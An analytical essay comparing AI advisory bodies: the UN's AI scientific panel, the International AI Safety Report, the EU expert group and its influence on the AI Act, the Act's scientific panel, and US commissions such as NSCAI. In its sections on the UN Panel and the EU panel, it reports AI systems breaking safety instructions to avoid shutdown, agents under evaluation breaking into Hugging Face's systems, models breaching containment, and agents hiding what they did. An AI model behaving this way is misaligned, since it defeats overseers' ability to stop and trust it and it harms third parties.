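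An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the panel's 40 places. The Secretary-General recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly voted on them as a single list in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

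The American delegate had requested the vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and accused the UN of trying to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so her objection fits what it might lead to better than its current powers. The United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Britain, which voted in favour, urged the new members to agree on working rules and publish them.

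The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Two Americans are members despite their government's vote.

### What the UN Panel has published

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after that first meeting. By then its members had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They do not mention outside review of the draft in their account of the process, and they describe consulting external experts as a later step. The comprehensive version is due in 2027.

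In its report, the Panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It cites rapid gains on difficult tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems on which the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Knowledge of the systems' safety has grown more slowly, partly because developers design most of the safety tests and choose which results to share with governments. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

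Much of the report concerns who builds AI and who benefits from it:

- **Concentration.** The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In 2025 private companies produced 91% of notable models.
- **Language.** People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI works well in only a few of them. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment.
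- **Practical conditions.** In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes causes. It prevented blindness because a network of clinics could treat the people it identified.
- **Rules.** The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics. Few of them come with any measurement of whether they work.

The Panel's treatment of jobs shows how an assessment can handle conflicting results. One study found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others. Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel gives both results and suggests that institutions may explain the difference. But the American figure is for young workers in particular occupations, so the studies may conflict less than they seem to. The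 Panel later lists the overall effect on labour markets among the questions it can't yet answer with confidence, along with economy-wide productivity and the extent of the risk from deliberately engineered pandemics.

In places the Panel comes close to recommending policy. It writes that "more sustained processes are needed" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and calls a platform at the UN "one promising option". It also suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help. These may be good ideas, but a UN body is not a neutral judge of whether the UN should host such a platform. Staff from the UN's digital technology office run most of the Panel's secretariat, although Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer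 to the Panel on the content, and the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

The Panel wrote the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN scheduled for 6–7 July in Geneva. More than 30 of the Panel's 40 members were due to attend. Delegates had less than a week to read the report beforehand. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page has the full text only in English and French, and the summary in all six UN languages.

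The report's reception in Geneva can reveal only a limited amount, because governments had no procedure for accepting or rejecting it and even warm applause would not have committed them to anything. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary on their own authority, and they will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities only around the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

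Tucker and colleagues' objection that the Panel put catastrophic risk ahead of present harms is only partly fair. Six of the report's eight main findings are about inequality, concentration, practical use, information and human rights, and the summary covers present harms such as sexual deepfakes before catastrophic ones. The criticism fits the publicity better, because Bengio stressed in the press release that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

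The Panel's next publication also fits the criticism. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September the Panel published a thematic brief on the incident, which is summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that differs from what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. In his view, all three had now come together in a real system.

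The Panel drew two lessons from the break-in. The obvious one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which it considered more serious, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security might not solve this second problem, because a capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

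The Panel worked fast for an international scientific body, and its brief reached world leaders as they gathered in New York. But the Panel issued the brief as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Two days later Bengio published *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in which he told Council members they faced "an unprecedented threat". The website's introduction to the speech includes the sentence "We must act now." He is entitled to that opinion, but the Panel is supposed to leave policy to governments, and many listeners will not separate the co-chair's views from the Panel's.

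### How do they compare with the IPCC?

The UK government drew on the IPCC's practice when it set up the Safety Report. The three bodies still divide power between governments and experts quite differently.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, together with experts | The chair, with advice from national nominees | The members, within the General Assembly's mandate |
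| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The chair and writers | The members |
| Cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates in 2025 | One year, plus thematic briefs |
| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | British commission; secretariat shared with Mila | Voluntary contributions, so far from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
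| How it shows disagreement | Standard terms for uncertainty; recorded dissent | Discussion in the text; the 2024 rules also allow advisers' footnotes or an appendix | Lists of evidence gaps; a statement that members broadly agree but need not endorse every point |

The UN Panel's way of showing disagreement is the least informative, because readers learn that some members may reject some of the findings but can't tell which findings or how many members. The Panel says its job includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It could start by marking the passages on which its own members disagreed.

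Leaving out government approval saves time, though less than the table suggests. The Panel's preliminary report has only 58 pages, while IPCC reports run to thousands of pages and go through several rounds of review, so they would take years even without the final negotiation.

The larger gain from avoiding line-by-line government approval is that the Panel can write things governments dislike. The Panel states that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change. It also describes the power a country gains when it can cut off others' access to computing. Delegates from the countries concerned would probably have softened both passages. Approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to Oweke, and the United States and China are already competing over AI. Under a line-by-line procedure,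 a government that opposed the whole project could have held up the text for months.

But the negotiation also gives governments a stake in the result. A delegation that has approved a sentence about the causes of warming can't easily dispute it in treaty talks the next year. No government has approved any sentence in the Safety Report or the UN Panel's report, so the countries at New Delhi could leave the Safety Report out of their declaration without going back on anything they had agreed to. Line-by-line approval also forces officials to read the summary closely and ask the authors what it means, which is probably useful in countries that have few AI specialists of their own.

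The American position shows how hard it is to decide whether governments should negotiate the text of these reports. The United States stayed out of the second Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel's members. If American officials had negotiated the text, they might have weakened it, or they might have accepted a milder version that they would later have to stand by. Neither AI report shows which would have happened, because governments did not negotiate the text of either.

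Some arrangements fall between these extremes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a separate advisory council that could review the UN report and add footnotes. The Safety Report's 2024 rules gave national advisers a similar right. A footnote lets a government object publicly without changing what the scientists wrote. UN members did not include such a council in the resolution, but the resolution does not prevent the Panel from inviting written comments from governments and publishing them next to the report.

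### Who has used the reports?

In the clearest recorded uses of the reports, governments passed them on. Australia's industry department republished the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with a short summary and the names of its Australian contributors. DSIT wrote to a House of Commons committee about the 2025 edition, explaining what it covered and Britain's part in it. Both examples are modest, because national advisers undertake to promote the findings at home, as Australia did, and DSIT was describing a report it had commissioned.

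The UN Panel is a more independent user of the Safety Reports, at least on paper. It cites the second report for the evidence dilemma and for the statement that society largely depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety. The Panel has also had direct access to governments. Its founding resolution lets the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and a transcript from the United Nations (2026) records one briefing on 19 June, before the Panel published its first report.

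None of these examples shows a government, regulator or court deciding something differently because of either report. The UN Panel has had only a few months, and Parliament or a regulator may need years to turn a finding into a rule. It is fairer to expect results from the Safety Report, which has been available in some form since May 2024, but it makes no recommendations, so its influence on a law may be hard to see. The best evidence would be an official document that cites the report as a reason for a decision.

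### Do two panels help or duplicate each other?

The UN says its Panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses. It contrasts the Panel's continuing work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", which is a poor description of the Safety Report. That report had already produced an interim version, two full editions and two updates before the Panel first met. The UN has a better argument on membership and scope. The General Assembly appoints the Panel, which reports to every member state, while fewer than a sixth of those states nominate advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel also covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

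Bengio and colleagues gave the UN Panel as one reason for narrowing the second edition of the Safety Report to emerging risks, leaving broader social questions to others. But the Panel covered the reliability of tests, deceptive models and biological misuse, all subjects in the Safety Report, and then devoted its first brief to loss of control. Its list of planned topics had included the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. A second panel could add most on these topics, because the Safety Report covers them far less or not at all.

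Besides Bengio, several people have roles in both projects. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the second Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another Panel member, was India's nominee to the Safety Report in July 2025, and Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee. The overlap makes coordination easier and probably prevents contradictions caused by misunderstanding.

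But the overlap also means that agreement between the reports is weak confirmation. The same person leads or co-leads both panels, some of the same scientists advised on both reports, and the second panel cites the first. If both warn that developers can't reliably control AI agents, the warning may well be correct, but the second report adds much less support for it than a minister might reasonably assume.

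One practical reason to keep both for now is that either could lose its backing. The Safety Report relies on British support and has no permanent host. UN members may decide the Panel's future at a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, well before the panelists' terms end in February 2029. A merger would save experts' time, and placing the Safety Report under the UN would give it a permanent host. But that move would also expose the Safety Report, the more established of the two projects, to the 2027 review and to American opposition at the UN.

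It would be better if the Safety Report remained the detailed technical assessment of the most capable systems. The UN Panel could cite it on those questions and spend its own time on languages, public services, children and the effects of AI in poorer countries, where it has found the evidence thin. The two bodies could also check each other better if Bengio did not lead both.

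## Did Europe's expert group shape the EU AI Act?

Unlike the UN Panel and the Safety Report, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the EU expert group) had to recommend policy. The Commission then proposed the AI Act, so the group's recommendations can be compared with the law. Many of the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems came from the group, but lawmakers took the Act's legal structure, its definition of AI and its rules for general-purpose models mainly from elsewhere.

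### Four texts in two years

The Commission set up the expert group in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and policy recommendations for governments. The fullest inside account is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha coordinated the group, so she knew the process well and had a stake in defending it. The 52 members had six months to produce a first draft of the guidelines and three more to revise it. They had to adopt texts by consensus if possible, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but none did.

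The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, had five ethical principles and ten requirements. After more than 500 public comments, the final version of 8 April 2019 had four principles and seven requirements. It dropped the principle of "beneficence", a duty to do good, and added a requirement on society and the environment. Each requirement came with questions for developers to ask about their own systems. Members had wanted to try these questions on real cases before publishing them but ran out of time, so organisations tested them afterwards, until December 2019.

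The second document, from June 2019, contained 33 recommendations, ranging from research funding and skills to new legal duties (Inside Privacy, 2019). The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. According to the Commission, the group finished in July 2020 with a final self-assessment checklist, also available as a web tool, and a paper on applying the recommendations in healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector.

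### From seven requirements to binding articles

The Commission set out its plans in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The heaviest duties are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The Commission wrote in the accompanying memorandum that it had derived the requirements for these systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. This statement is better evidence of the group's influence than a resemblance between the two texts, although the Commission had a reason to present its bill as the product of long consultation.

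| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Nearest duty for high-risk systems in the Act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight | Oversight became binding; the wider idea of human agency did not |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15, on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Binding |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on the quality of data | Data quality became binding; privacy stayed mainly with existing data-protection law |
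| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13, on documentation, logs and instructions | Binding, mostly for the benefit of regulators and business users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on bias in data; Article 16, on accessibility | Partly binding; involving affected people in design stayed voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty | Left mostly to voluntary codes of conduct |
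| Accountability | Article 17, on quality management, and later articles on incidents and complaints | Partly binding |

Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must examine its training data for bias, build in automatic logs, write instructions for employers and design the product so that a person can override it. These requirements all have counterparts in the expert group's ethics guidelines. The company must also put the product through a conformity assessment, attach a CE mark and register it in an EU database, and it faces fines if it breaks the rules. The guidelines contain no such system. They do encourage reducing the software's energy use and consulting job applicants about its design, but the Act doesn't require the company to do either.

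The pilot seems to have helped the Commission choose which requirements to put into law. The White Paper reported that existing law already covered several of the seven, but that in many sectors no law specifically dealt with transparency, traceability and human oversight. All three became articles of the Act. The group could plausibly have had real influence this way, because its checklist gave officials a means of finding gaps in the law.

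Parliament wanted to go further, and its June 2023 position added an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, nearly all in the group's words. The article would have applied to every AI system, including those outside the high-risk category. Negotiators removed it and moved the principles to a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties. *Recital 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven of the group's items and describes them as "non-binding ethical principles". The group had called them requirements and used the word "principles" for the four more abstract ideas behind them.

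The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) discusses the group at most length in Recital 27, which understates the group's influence. Recital 7 is more useful evidence because it states that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account. The articles contain much more of the group's thinking, though they don't mention the group.

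The group's ideas, already in its ethics guidelines and the Act, may also appear in technical standards, the detailed documents that companies can follow to show that they comply. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts who were writing these standards and found that they avoided difficult choices about values by keeping the text general. The standards therefore risk repeating the ethics guidelines when companies need to know what to measure. Like the guidelines and the Act, they could call for "fairness" without specifying how much unequal treatment is too much.

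### The call for risk-based rules

In June 2019 the group recommended stricter regulation for riskier AI systems and a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks. The Act follows that pattern. It bans a few uses, regulates high-risk ones heavily, requires disclosure of AI in some others, and leaves most systems alone.

The match is close, but risk-based regulation was already a common idea. Product-safety law set stricter requirements for medical devices than for desk lamps. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a national expert body, proposed a five-level risk scheme in October 2019, before the White Paper. The EU expert group probably made a risk-based law easier to agree on, since companies, unions and academics had all endorsed the approach, but the Commission could easily have chosen it without the group.

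The narrower recommendations are easier to trace:

- The group asked governments to consider a compulsory assessment for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The Act has two. Developers assess their own products in most cases, and some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the second duty begins.
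- It wanted AI systems to tell people that they are not human. Article 50 now requires this of chatbots, unless it is obvious.
- It suggested letting people donate their data for particular purposes. Something similar appeared in another law, the Data Governance Act of 2022, as "data altruism".
- It also proposed a duty of care on suppliers of consumer AI, to make their services accessible. The Act has accessibility rules for high-risk systems but no such general duty.

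### The fight over red lines

Some members wanted the guidelines to name things that nobody should do with AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had the job of working out these "red lines" with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning researcher. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger gave his account in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the guidelines came out. He said the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable", and industry members and others then insisted on dropping "red lines" as well. The published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead.

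Metzinger called this "ethics washing", a term that usually means using voluntary ethics to avoid binding law. He accused industry of organising ethical debates to buy time. But he had signed the guidelines, and he thought they were the best of their kind in the world.

The group had already adopted the softer wording in its December 2018 draft, which advised readers to watch for "areas of critical concern", so the public consultation that followed can't have been responsible. The final guidelines kept a trace of the harder position, stating that work "should not proceed in that form" where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

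A few months later, without naming Metzinger, Smuha gave good replies to the claim that the group as a whole was helping to prevent a law. She argued that critics were blaming the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. She also pointed out that the group had written in the guidelines that they were no substitute for regulation, and in June had called for the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns.

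Smuha's other defence is that the group worked by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. This defence is weaker, because a consensus rule also lets a minority block a sentence, which is what Metzinger complained about. The 90% threshold at Asilomar in 2017 had a similar effect on the principle about autonomous weapons. Smuha adds that members often did not divide by the type of organisation they came from on the most controversial points, such as beneficence and artificial general intelligence, which they debated until the last hour of their last meeting. She doesn't say whether this was also true of weapons or scoring.

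The June recommendations were firmer than the guidelines, and included a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. The Act, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
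- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions for certain serious cases

Of Metzinger's three red lines, the Act bans only social scoring, by companies as well as governments. It does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military AI. It also does not ban AI beyond human control, though developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks.

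The group was not solely responsible for the ban on social scoring. The Commission received the group's recommendation in June 2019, but its White Paper eight months later contained no list of bans. In January 2021 some 60 civil society organisations wrote to demand red lines, and that April the Commission proposed four prohibitions. Parliament later pushed for most of the other prohibitions. The public campaign explains the timing better than the group's report does, although campaigners could point out that the Commission's own experts had already asked for a ban.

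The charge of ethics washing was wrong as a prediction, because a binding law followed. Neither the law nor Smuha's reply contradicts Metzinger's account of how the wording changed.

### Whose definition of AI?

The definition of an "AI system" decides which products the Act covers, so it is a good test of whose text lawmakers used. The EU expert group's 2018 draft defined AI as systems "designed by humans that, given a complex goal," perceive their surroundings, interpret data, reason about it and choose the best action. That definition suits a robot or a self-driving car better than a program that writes text.

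Lawmakers chose a different definition. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may keep adapting once it is in use, and works out from its input what to produce, such as a decision, recommendation, prediction or piece of content. This is almost exactly the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

The OECD had its own expert group, with more than 50 members from governments, business, universities and civil society. It met between September 2018 and February 2019, while the EU group was writing its guidelines. Governments turned its proposals into the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. The attached definition described AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

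The Commission borrowed from the OECD's definition of AI in its 2021 proposal, but added "content" to the outputs and attached a list of programming techniques. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act's final text, the OECD revised its definition. It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", since a trained system can pursue a goal that nobody wrote down. It also added "content", borrowing the term from the Commission's proposal. The EU then dropped the list of techniques from its definition and adopted nearly all of the OECD's new wording.

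The two expert groups' ideas reached the Act by different routes. The EU group gave its work to the Commission, which was free to keep the parts it liked. The OECD group's work went to governments, which adopted it, and the United States and Japan were already using its definition of AI by the time the EU chose one. In recital 12, lawmakers give legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance as reasons for staying close to international organisations. A company that sells AI in several countries also benefits if they all define AI the same way. These advantages disappear if the EU changes the wording on its own, even to improve it, so the EU had a strong reason to copy the definition.

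The AI Act drew more clearly on the OECD text than on the EU group's work, but the OECD's 2019 experts didn't necessarily have more influence. Government delegates had revised the experts' definition before the Act used it. Companies will probably notice the EU group's contribution more, because it affects what they have to do with high-risk systems that the definition covers.

### What else could explain the Act?

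Gornet concludes that the group notably influenced the Act, but that the Act also builds on the EU's data-protection regulation and its product-safety rules. Conformity assessments, CE marks and harmonised standards all come from product safety, where the EU had used them for decades on goods such as toys and machinery. These product-safety origins explain the Act's form very well, but they explain less well why it covers human oversight and bias, which a law about machinery would not normally address.

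In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission published the White Paper in that time and took another 14 months to propose the bill. Her promise came three weeks after the group's recommendations, so they could have encouraged it. But the Commission had made an "adequate ethical and legal framework" part of its AI strategy in April 2018, before the group existed, so some kind of legislation was likely anyway.

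In October 2020 Parliament formally asked the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, and recital 8 of the Act cites that request. Parliament later pushed for more prohibitions and for the assessment of fundamental rights. Its members also tried to write the guidelines' principles into an article, which shows that they too had read the guidelines, so the expert group had some of its effect through them.

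Companies lobbied over the text, first from inside the expert group and later from outside it. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to lighten the rules for general-purpose systems. That November, France, Germany and Italy, which had AI start-ups to protect, argued that developers of the largest models should regulate themselves. Lobbying explains some of the exemptions and compromises better than it explains why the EU wanted a law.

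OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal. The Council's negotiating position, which European Sources Online dates to 6 December 2022, six days later, already had provisions on general-purpose AI. So ChatGPT can't explain the high-risk rules or the first interest in general-purpose models. But it helps explain why Parliament added much tougher duties for the developers of these models in June 2023 and why the final Act has a whole chapter on them. The expert group's guidelines had no separate rules for such models.

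The group's own contribution is also hard to separate from the work of others. Its first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, another Commission advisory body, and several governments were drafting principles at the same time. Similar requirements might have reached the Commission without the group. The group added a single version that all its members could sign, with questions detailed enough for companies to test. Zara (2024), in *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union*, notes that secrecy makes officials very difficult to interview about expert groups, so evidence of the group's influence has to come mostly from the texts.

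### The Act's scientific panel

The Act also created a standing scientific panel of independent experts that, unlike the EU expert group, has the legal right to make officials consider its warnings. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It helps develop tests, advises on which models count as posing "systemic risk", and can assist national regulators.

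Its strongest power is the "qualified alert". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations in training. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the procedure:

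1. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. At least a simple majority must vote for it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert. It must either decide to act or close the case.
4. If it acts, it can demand documents, have the model evaluated or ask the developer to take measures. The Commission can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings duties on risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity.

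The panel can also ask for a company's documents. The member leading a task needs the support of 20 people, a third of the panel, and the AI Office may still refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only that member and the others assigned to the task see the material. The Commission may separately appoint panel members to evaluate a model. The panel can't fine a company or take a model off the market. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide its secretariat, although the panel may need to challenge the AI Office's decisions.

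The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026. National governments had insisted on at least one expert from each country where a qualified candidate applied. Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament and was involved in negotiating the Act, objected in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that small countries might have nobody with the right knowledge. He thought earlier European expert groups had produced mixed results because their members were generalists who did not work closely with the latest technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

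The members arrived just before the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Shortly before that date, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident that the UN Panel later examined.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping their developers' control, a subject close to the one that had divided the 2019 group until the end. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes these questions: in which cases models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies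 had changed since. Two days before publication, the panel had met in person for the first time to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The Commission mentions no qualified alert.

Within six months of the panel's appointment, the AI Office included experts' questions in an official demand to two of the world's leading AI companies. The Office might have asked much the same questions without the experts, and it has not published a draft that would show what they changed. The companies' answers will matter more if the panel uses them to press for an evaluation.

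The Act itself may be an obstacle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawmakers presumably had in mind experiments that stay in the laboratory. If the exemption holds even when a model escapes and attacks somebody else's computers, an alert about an unreleased model may lead to no action, however many members vote for it.

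## Do commissions in the United States get their advice into law?

A few US commissions do get their advice into law. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, got at least 13 provisions into one defence law after sending draft clauses to the legislators writing the bill. Much of the advice from a California working group appeared in a 2025 state law, although the group drafted no clauses and the senator behind the law had written similar provisions before the group existed. Other American bodies with equally prominent members had much less effect.

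### A commission that drafted its own clauses

Elise Stefanik, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill for an AI commission in March 2018. Congress included the commission in that year's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commission's task was to recommend ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies for national security and defence. The commission was due to close in October 2020 but lasted a year longer.

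Two cabinet secretaries and the senior members of six congressional committees chose NSCAI's 15 commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. According to NSCAI's list of nominations, the top Republican on the House Armed Services Committee chose Schmidt, and the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee chose Work. Those two committees write the defence bill, so some of the people who would decide on the commission's advice had picked its leaders.

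The law required NSCAI to publish an initial report and an annual one. The commissioners decided to publish every quarter as well, citing the speed of the technology and the congressional calendar in *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). The President usually sends a budget request early in the year, the committees write the defence bill over the following months, and Congress tends to pass it in December. Advice that arrives too late for one bill can wait a year for the next. The commission released its first memo in March 2020, shortly after the budget request, with a table of proposed spending and an appendix of legislative language.

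Draft legislative text saves congressional aides a lot of work. If a panel only recommends hiring more AI specialists, someone still has to find the statute that governs hiring, work out what to change and check which committee can change it. NSCAI could do this itself because it had full-time staff. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari also thanks government departments for lending civilian and military personnel, and congressional staff for working closely with the commission.

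The final report came out in March 2021, again with draft bills and executive orders. The commission planned to spend its last six months trying to get specific proposals into the next defence act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

### How many recommendations became law?

The best count comes from James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for military AI. At a hearing in September 2020, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), he counted 11 provisions in the House version of the defence bill for 2021. At a hearing six months later, published as the committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he counted 13 in the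 final act. Most of them concerned the AI workforce. Langevin had championed the provisions with Stefanik, so he had a reason to make the total sound impressive, but anyone can check it against the act.

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, cites the commission's former spokesperson for a figure of 19 recommendations in the same act. Both numbers may be right, because Langevin counted provisions that came from the March 2020 memo, one provision can carry out several recommendations, and the commission issued more advice later that year.

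The only firm number for the 2022 act comes from an early stage, when Langevin announced in a press release that the House committee had adopted 11 amendments based on the commission's work (Vote Smart, *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*). Congress often drops clauses after that stage. Lamberth (2021), of the think tank CNAS, found "several" of the commission's recommendations in the final act and wanted more, especially on recruitment and research infrastructure.

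| Defence act | Stage | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | House version | 11 provisions | Langevin |
| 2021 | Final act | 13 provisions | Langevin |
| 2021 | Final act | 19 recommendations | The commission's former spokesperson |
| 2022 | House committee | 11 amendments | Langevin |
| 2022 | Final act | "Several" recommendations | Lamberth |

The Batch, crediting the magazine Wired, reports a far larger number, saying the commission's recommendations entered more than 190 laws in 2021 alone. That is impossible, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws on all subjects that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* found at least four laws with AI provisions from the previous two-year Congress. The figure of 190 may include bills or individual clauses.

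The 13 provisions were also weaker in places than the advice behind them. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), by the university's institute for human-centred AI, makes it possible to compare the two:

- The commission wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress moved the post up from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, one step short.
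- It wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up a steering committee on emerging technology, with a senior intelligence official as one of three chairs. Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to create a committee but did not require it, and named nobody from the intelligence director's office as a member.
- It proposed both a study and a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. Congress ordered the study.

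The commission can't take all the credit even for these. Stanford HAI claims a leading role in the legislation on the research resource. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance* (2021) points out that many of the act's AI provisions built on bills that members had already introduced. The commission also asked Congress to double non-defence AI research funding to $2 billion immediately, but a month before the memo appeared, the President's budget had called for doubling it by 2022. The commission has a stronger claim to clauses like the one on testing recruits' computational thinking, since it is hard to think of anyone else who was lobbying for that.

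The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), which advised Congress on cybersecurity, did better in the same act. It counted 27 provisions drawn from 25 of its recommendations. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, found that 25 of the commission's 52 legislative proposals (48%) were adopted, compared with about 31% adopted in full for commissions that did not follow a disaster. Langevin was a Solarium commissioner and Mike Gallagher, another member of his subcommittee, was its co-chair, so they could sponsor their own recommendations.

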